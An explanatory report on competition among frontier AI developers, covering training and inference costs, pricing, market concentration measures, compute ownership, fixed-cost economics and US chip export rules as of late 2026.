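# Competition and Incentives Among the Companies That Train Frontier AI Models

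## The companies that train frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can write software, read a contract and work through a physics problem, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Models don't stay at the frontier for long. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's best large model in early 2026, scored 30 on one widely used scale. Its successor, released a little over seven months later, scored 53, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

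Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train frontier models. In *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps data on the industry, credits "a handful of companies and research labs" with the most powerful systems. These firms compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors' money. Several of them also warn publicly that what they are building could do great harm. Critics think the rivalry pushes firms to test less and release sooner. Some of the firms reply that rivals can also copy each other's good practices. The dispute depends partly on what a model costs to build, what the firms sell, and who their rivals are.

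### Training, inference and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text (each about a word or part of a word), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later stages reward answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. The developer then freezes the weights and runs the trained model to answer users, which is called inference.

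Both activities consume compute, the computing power that goes into training or running models. Engineers count it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chips. A common rule of thumb says that pretraining takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and that producing one token at inference takes about 2 × N. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on twenty trillion tokens. Those are invented round numbers, but not silly ones. Pretraining then takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for roughly five weeks if they ran at 40% of their peak speed. Each token the finished model writes takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, so users would have to draw sixty trillion tokens out of it before inference had cost as much as pretraining. (Many current models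 use only some of their parameters for any given token, and then N counts only those.)

Developers pay for training before a model has any customers, while inference costs grow with use. But spending on inference, like spending on training, can also increase capability. Most leading models now have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. A single score for a model therefore depends on how much was spent on each question.

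Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. The unit is convenient but crude. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that a new chip can improve inference by much more than its peak speed suggests, and Epoch has therefore built a separate index of inference performance.

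### How developers sell their models

The most familiar way developers reach customers is through a subscription to a chatbot or coding tool, at a fixed monthly fee. Programmers and businesses more often pay by the token for an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Google, for example, began selling Gemini 4 Neon in both forms at once in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists an API price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with a 10,000-token document and a 2,000-token answer costs six cents.

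List prices are a poor guide to what a job costs because models differ in how much text they generate while working. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a bit under three times Google's rates for Neon. But on the same set of test tasks, the average bill for Fable 5.2 was $26.54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, about four times the $6.44 for Neon.

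The third way is to publish the weights. Anyone with suitable machines can download and run an open-weight model without paying the developer for each use, and the developer cannot take it back, though some licences restrict commercial use. A developer can also sell access first and release the weights later. When Artificial Analysis tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it classed the model as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Developers that publish weights can still earn revenue. Epoch reports that the leading Chinese AI firms, several of which publish weights, earn money from consumer apps, model access, projects for companies and governments, licence fees, and the extra cloud and advertising business that a popular model brings in.

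Companies do not always release a new model to everyone immediately. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users. Public rankings therefore compare the models that companies have chosen to show, which may not be their best.

### System cards and safety frameworks

People arguing about whether these firms behave responsibly often refer to two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. A system card describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards, and the developer usually publishes it on the day the model is released.

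OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in 2026, with production safeguards switched off to measure what the model itself could do. One test, ExploitBench, checks whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model for cyber work. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

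OpenAI deserves some credit for applying its own rule to its own product and reaching an inconvenient answer. It also wrote the rule, chose the tests and decided what counted as enough protection. Outside experts ran some of the evaluations, but OpenAI made the decision to release.

### How the field formed

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Google bought the company in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they worried that Google would otherwise have no serious competitor. Donations could not cover the cost of research on large models, so OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. In 2021, former OpenAI staff led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic, which they presented as a company focused on safety.

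The companies competed mostly through research papers until 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public. Within months, large technology companies were reorganizing in response. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in Hangzhou with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer.

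So many Chinese companies entered at about this time that people there called it a "war of a hundred models". Moonshot was founded during this rush, while Z.ai had grown out of Tsinghua University some years earlier. But by late 2024, two of the six best-known Chinese start-ups had switched from pretraining their own models to building apps.

Meta had been the main American champion of open weights with its Llama models. In 2025, after a disappointing Llama release, it reorganised its AI staff into a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, and its shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*).

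Much of this history involves people leaving one laboratory to start another. Musk helped found two of the firms. The rivals often know each other personally, and some left their previous laboratories over disagreements about how to build AI safely.

### The field in December 2026

The table below covers twelve firms. Where a company sells a family of models with no clear leader, the table lists the family's name. A public benefit corporation is a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

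| Firm | Owner or legal type | Strongest public model or family | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with shares on the Nasdaq | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent is Alphabet | Gemini 4 Neon | Closed |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX | Grok | Closed, apart from some older versions |
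| Meta | US company with public shareholders | Muse | Some closed, some open |
| Amazon | US company with public shareholders | Nova and other in-house models | Some closed, some open |
| Microsoft | US company with public shareholders | MAI and the smaller Phi models | Some closed, some open |
| Mistral | Private French company | Mistral Large | Open |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company with hedge-fund backing | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open |
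| Alibaba | Chinese company with public shareholders | Qwen | Some closed, some open |
| Moonshot | Chinese start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight, but unreleased as of late October |
| Z.ai | Chinese company with shares in Hong Kong | GLM-5.3 | Open |

Not all twelve companies are frontier developers in the strict sense. Amazon and Microsoft matter to the race mainly as owners of data centres and as investors in other firms on the list. Artificial Analysis shows a chart alongside Fable 5.2's results that compares 27 models from 16 makers, and neither company had a model on it. The chart includes several companies missing from the table, among them Tencent, Xiaomi, Nvidia and the American start-up Thinking Machines. The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a firm can fall and still count as "near" it.

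### Who led in November 2026

The two rankings that come up most often are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Each combines a model's results on many tests, called benchmarks, into one number so that people can compare models. The number measures success at tasks that someone can set and score, which is related to usefulness in real work but not the same.

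Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index when it was released on 9 November. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists those two models at the top of the index. Google was a little behind in October, when *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score of 166 for Gemini 4 Argon, the closest Google had been to the front since February.

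According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point jump equals about four months of progress, and Argon's three-point deficit in October equals two to three months. The scores are also uncertain, so a lead of a point or two probably means little. Epoch gave only a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although the two had shared first place in October.

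Artificial Analysis ranked the models in a similar order. Fable 5.2 came first with 65. GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62, up from its predecessor's 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 61 and 60, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59, so three companies held the top five places. The best models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, were far behind in the October results, with 32 each.

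These scores are weighted averages of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on office-type knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The results depend a good deal on the choice of tests. At the end of September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the older version of the index. Four weeks later Artificial Analysis brought in harder and more private tests, and the same two models, at the same effort settings, scored 50 and 57. The same revision widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. The new tests may simply be better, since developers cannot easily train on questions they have never seen.

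In the October round, six models led at least one of the nine tests, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, on a test of reading complex documents. A high rank did not mean a model could replace staff. Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

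## How concentrated the field is

A field of twelve firms could be an open contest or a near-monopoly, depending on how large each firm is. Concentration matters for safety as well as for prices. A few rivals might find it easier to agree on a slower pace, while a firm with many rivals close behind may feel unable to slow down.

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in this example. The result is below four because squaring gives large firms extra weight. The largest firm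 here is four times the size of the smallest but adds sixteen times as many points.

US antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the agencies' 2023 guidelines, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal firms would score 2,000 and six would score 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points, although the companies can try to rebut this. When firms with shares of a% and b% merge, the index rises by 2ab, so a merger of the two smallest firms in the example would raise it by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. The presumption applies only to mergers, so a firm that grows to 60% by selling a better product doesn't trigger it.

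### Five answers to one question

The index is easy to calculate from market shares, but those shares are mostly unknown for AI models, so researchers use substitutes for sales. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected or calculated the index for many layers of the AI supply chain. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated it for the inference market, where developers sell access to trained models. Their results are equivalent to markets with anywhere from about twenty equal-sized competitors to fewer than two.

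| What the shares measure | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model releases, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 firms | Akimitsu |
| Model usage on one platform | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 firms | Akimitsu |
| Cloud revenue | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 firms | Akimitsu |
| Inference market, from proxies | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 firms | Du |
| Frontier-model releases, by country | January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 countries | Akimitsu |

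The figure of 490 comes from a count of releases in Epoch AI's database, where each model counts once regardless of how many people use it. The sample contains 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, so it must include many that were never near the top of a ranking. The count is decent evidence that many organizations can train a large model, but poor evidence about whose models people pay for.

Akimitsu took usage shares from OpenRouter, which passes requests from customers' software to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of the usage and no other reached 16%. The index of 1,149 is a lower bound because it leaves out the squared shares of the small providers that OpenRouter groups together. The omission doesn't matter much, because with the largest shares this small, the index couldn't exceed about 1,640 however the rest of the usage was split.

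The choice of platform matters more. OpenRouter suits people who like to switch between models, and its data exclude use through ChatGPT subscriptions or direct purchases from Anthropic. Akimitsu calls the measure a snapshot of one platform, not a census. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter that month, against 33% for American developers. The whole market is very unlikely to be split this way, since OpenAI's own products have around a billion users.

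Du's concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% and the top four firms' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%, while DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. OpenAI's 34% share alone contributes 1,156 points, slightly more than Akimitsu's entire usage index. The two papers describe very different markets, or at least very different customers.

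It is hard to say how far to trust Du's shares, because Du had no data on transaction volume and relied on proxies without explaining how they work. I would give more weight to the direction in which the shares moved than to their level.

 The fall fits the history of the field, since few of OpenAI's present rivals had a model on sale in early 2023.

Du's label for the latest value is wrong, however. The paper calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", using a band that runs from 1,500 to 2,500. That band comes from the previous merger guidelines, according to *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The agencies set the threshold for "highly concentrated" at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010, and returned it to 1,800 in 2023, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) and the Department of Justice explain. After the change of government in 2025,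 the Federal Trade Commission announced in February that it would keep the 2023 guidelines, according to the Washington Examiner's *FTC maintains Biden-era merger guidelines* (2025). Under the guidelines in force when Du wrote, 2,086 is highly concentrated. The long decline gives some support to Du's conclusion that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent, but the market is still above the threshold that Du says it has crossed.

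The country figure is the least reliable of the five because it rests on just 23 models released by July 2026. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would cut the index by about 340 points. The 2025 data are more reliable. Chinese organizations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index between 4,000 and 4,200. That is well above the 2,977 that Akimitsu reports for 2023, so the rise doesn't depend on the partial year. The country index is useful for questions about national power and export controls, but it is of little use to a customer, because companies in the same country, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, compete with each other.

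Cloud computing looks moderately concentrated, with an index of 1,410 and 63% of revenue going to the three largest providers. But the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, puts the top three's share at 74% in 2023. Even if those three were equal in size, that share would put the index at 1,825 or more, just over the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Cloud revenue also covers far more than AI, including file storage and website hosting.

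### Counting developers

The OECD gets around missing sales data by counting developers. It found 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. This count gives a tiny start-up the same weight as Google, so the OECD also tracks which developers reach what it calls the AI Economic Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no rival offers the same quality for less money. The OECD measures quality by scores on standard benchmarks and price by what developers charge per token.

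Suppose one model scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, a second scores 40 and costs $1, and a third scores 35 and costs $3. The first two are on the frontier, but the third isn't because the second is both better and cheaper. By this test, the number of developers on the frontier rose from 2 to 8 over about three years.

With more developers on this frontier, buyers have more worthwhile options at various prices, which fits the steep fall in quality-adjusted prices over the same period. It doesn't follow that all eight developers can build the most capable models, because a model can also reach the frontier by being cheap, as the second one in the example does. Developers also tend to stay on the frontier for only a few months. But the OECD describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few large firms dominate it, and nearly all the leading models come from the United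 States or China.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Compute is a more physical measure of size. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by adding up chip sales from company accounts and analysts' estimates, then dividing the total among buyers using company disclosures and reports of large purchases. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch repeats the calculation with different plausible values and takes the median result.

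Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone owned around a quarter of the total. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and include a large "other" category, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

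Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta use many of their own to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) looks at use instead, and estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably use less than half of the total. The table shows newer estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in H100-equivalents. The last column divides each median by 16 million, Epoch's central estimate of the chips in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

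| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million total. That total is uncertain because new chips take time to install. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and Epoch's central figure of 16 million assumes a three-month delay. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running, and 6.1 million would be just over half. The true share in that case would probably be a little smaller, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and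 Meta. The strongest claim the evidence seems to support is that the share is probably less than half.

The estimate for OpenAI is the best of the five because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into a number of chips. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts. A newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. The mix of chips that OpenAI probably rents averages about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, so 1.9 gigawatts is enough for roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave a similar figure, 1.64 million.

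The other estimates involve more guessing. Anthropic's starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI is not an ideal source on its main competitor, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The two ratios may differ because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

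Epoch AI estimates that 46% of Google's roughly 3.4 million operating H100-equivalents, or 1.58 million, can be attributed to Google DeepMind. Google has said that around half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and that DeepMind accounts for 57% of the other half. Those two percentages are judgment calls, and Epoch admits to "significant guesswork". It calls its estimate of how Meta divides its chips "vibe-sy".

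The HHI also depends heavily on how the market is defined. If the five developers were the entire market, their compute shares would give an index of about 2,220, which is highly concentrated. If the market includes all 16 million H100-equivalents, the same five firms contribute only about 325 points. The right definition depends on whether a chip now running an advertising system could realistically be moved to training a frontier model.

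### A share that grows by a third each year

OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been rising. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a deliberately simple projection. Suppose the two firms start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

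share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

Starting from 20%, the share reaches 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would exceed 100% after a little over five and a half years, which is impossible, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then. Starting from 15% instead lowers the five-year figure to 63%.

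The projection also assumes that growth in the compute available to everyone else slows from 2.75-fold in the first year to 1.3-fold by the fifth, because the two leaders take most of the new chips. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would presumably bid harder for chips long before the fifth year. Epoch expects that the leaders will eventually either slow down or drive up production across the whole industry.

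Later evidence fits the early part of the projection reasonably well. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% earlier in the year, so some of the extra spending went to higher prices rather than more compute.

### Suppliers further up the chain

The developers depend on a much narrower set of suppliers. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips, and Akimitsu gives that market a concentration index of 4,174. Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a working chip, which gives that market an index of 8,100. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the index there is 10,000. China produces about 99% of the world's primary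 gallium, a metal used in chips.

Akimitsu argues that people who worry about competition in AI have concentrated on the wrong layer of the supply chain. The argument is persuasive about sudden shortages, since losing a material such as gallium could stop chip production. A supplier's price matters less when its product is a tiny part of the total cost. If gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by 0.1%. But a bottleneck that all developers share doesn't determine how hard they compete with each other, and their rivalry is what affects testing and release dates.

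### Concentration and power over price

Two markets can have the same HHI even if one firm has led the first for twenty years, with customers who can't easily leave, while the leader in the second changes every few months. The index measures concentration at a single point in time, and in this industry it goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

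The index also treats firms as separate when they may depend on each other. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose models compete with Claude. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, another rival.

A high index also does not prove that firms have power over price, the ability to charge well above cost without losing too many customers. Akimitsu notes that a firm with a large share may lack this power if new competitors can enter easily or if its customers are powerful themselves. A firm can also have this power without a large share. A company that needs the best available model for a difficult job may have only two or three sellers to choose from, even if dozens of others offer cheaper models. Neither Akimitsu nor Du calculates a separate index for the most capable models, the index relevant to such a buyer.

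Prices offer more direct evidence. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek then released a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55. Du argues that no firm could profitably charge so little if reasoning were inherently expensive, and that OpenAI's price must have reflected market power. This is plausible, but it assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit at $0.55 and that the two models cost about the same to run, and Du demonstrates neither. If OpenAI did have that much power over price, a competitor took away a good part of it within months. Measuring what remains would require knowing what each developer spends to produce a token, which can't be worked out from market shares.

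## Why few firms reach the frontier and why the lead keeps changing

Economists would call research and training a fixed cost, because the bill is the same whether the finished model attracts a thousand customers or a billion. Inference is a variable cost, which grows with use. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of tasks a developer sells and c the cost of running the model for one task, then

average cost per task = F/q + c

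Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research and training and 50 cents on running each task. If it sells 10 billion tasks, the average cost is $1.00 + $0.50 = $1.50. Doubling sales to 20 billion halves the fixed cost per task to $0.50 and lowers the average to $1.00. A rival that spent the same amount on an equally good model but sells only 5 billion tasks has an average cost of $2.50. At a price of $2.00, the first firm makes a profit at either sales volume, while the rival can't cover its costs.

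Much of F is also a sunk cost, meaning a firm cannot recover it after leaving the market. The cost of chips is only partly sunk, because a firm that gives up can rent them to someone else. Researchers' salaries and the electricity used in a failed training run are entirely sunk.

Epoch AI broke down the spending of three developers, using press reports about Anthropic and the listing documents of two Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last row shows research compute spending divided by revenue.

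| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

The Chinese firms spent far less on research in total than Anthropic but far more per dollar earned, probably in part because they were at an earlier stage of building a business. The table also shows that Anthropic spent 60 cents of every dollar it earned on inference, so c is not trivial.

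Anthropic has grown a lot since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute and infrastructure spending in that quarter at nearly $10 billion. Research and inference together therefore cost just under 60 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in 2025. The two sources may not count compute the same way, but the formula predicts a large drop when sales grow faster than fixed costs.

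A developer has to keep paying F because a model stays near the frontier for months rather than years. The final training run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments, and that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

### Could one firm end up with the whole market?

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that this cost structure favours large firms through economies of scale and economies of scope. Economies of scale are the falling average cost in the example above. Economies of scope arise because the same model can check computer code and plan a holiday, so a developer can spread one F over many industries.

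Their main worry is that the market could tip, meaning that one firm's lead helps it pull further ahead until the others give up. Something similar happened in many digital platform markets, where entrants lost money for years, most ran out of it, and the survivors then earned monopoly profits. But network effects, which were one cause of that pattern, are weak in AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.

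Rising fixed costs are a better reason to expect tipping. If these costs grow faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer firms and moves towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. Korinek and Vipra did not know whether fixed costs or the market would grow faster. So far revenue has at least kept up. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion in August 2026. Their revenue grew about 4.5-fold a year, while their compute spending has been growing three- to fourfold a year.

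Forecasts of market structure in AI become outdated quickly. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a large lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking built from users' blind comparisons. The ranking implied that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time.

With products that similar, pricing seemed close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price equals c. A firm in that position never recovers F. Low prices are therefore compatible with tipping, because they would bankrupt the weaker firms. The obvious way to escape is to sell a better product, which means paying for another round of research.

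### Sutton's argument about quality

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. He distinguished industries where technology sets the cost of entry from those where firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising. He called this chosen spending endogenous sunk costs, because it depends on competition within the industry.

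Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the firms in a market together earn $10 billion before paying their fixed costs, and that each must sink $1 billion to enter. The market can support ten firms. If it grows tenfold and entry still costs $1 billion, it can support a hundred. But if buyers mostly choose the best product, each firm has a reason to spend more on quality, because winning customers is now worth ten times as much, and its rivals must match it or lose their sales. If spending per firm rises to $10 billion, the market can still support only ten.

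Sutton's result sets a minimum level of market concentration. It doesn't imply that a single firm will win, or that the same firms will remain the leaders.

The argument depends on two conditions that AI only partly meets. First, buyers must care enough about quality to switch for it. A company with a difficult engineering problem does, but much everyday work doesn't need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using frontier AI for such work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. Second, better quality must come mostly from sunk spending and add little to the cost of each unit. AI developers can improve quality through research, but also through longer reasoning at inference, which raises the cost of each task,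 as the tenfold range in Claude Opus 5.5's cost per task shows.

Sutton's mechanism fits the top of the market better than the rest. Many firms entered as the market grew, according to the OECD's count of developers, but three companies held the top five places on Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026.

### Compute, and a rule on renting it

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and more than twenty times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023.

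Developers spend on this scale partly because they can roughly predict how well a model will perform before they train it. They use scaling laws, which are patterns found by training models of many sizes, to estimate how performance improves with training compute. This makes a huge training run less risky, although scaling laws do not predict how much customers will pay for the result.

Money is not enough to reach the frontier if a government restricts access to chips. US export controls had kept the best Nvidia chips out of China for years, so Chinese developers rented them in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop firms from using remote access to get round limits on hardware exports, according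 to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026).

Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the US rule could delay it until 2027. These forecasts were made within a week of the rule taking effect, and nobody yet knows how many licences the US will grant. Chinese developers may also find ways to need less compute. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

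Over time, the rule could work against its purpose. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said tighter limits give Beijing more reason to speed up developing its own chips.

### Staff, data and feedback from users

Training a researcher to work on frontier models takes years, so higher pay mostly moves existing experts between firms. Korinek and Vipra point out that these experts prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues. A newcomer has neither, so it must pay extra to hire them away.

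The leading firms can afford a bidding war for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. In May 2026, Anthropic had revenue of roughly $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, so even very high salaries are small relative to revenue.

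Data is a less clear advantage. Good public text is running short, and many publishers now block the software that developers use to collect it. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's software. Google and Meta can use material from their own services, such as YouTube and Instagram. But developers increasingly train on text generated by other models, so those short of data need more compute instead.

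A popular product also gives its developer more data on what people ask for and where the model fails, which can improve the next version. Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that feedback can help a firm that is behind more than the leader if each extra batch of data adds less than the one before. For example, a firm with feedback from a million users may already have learned most of what it would learn from a hundred million.

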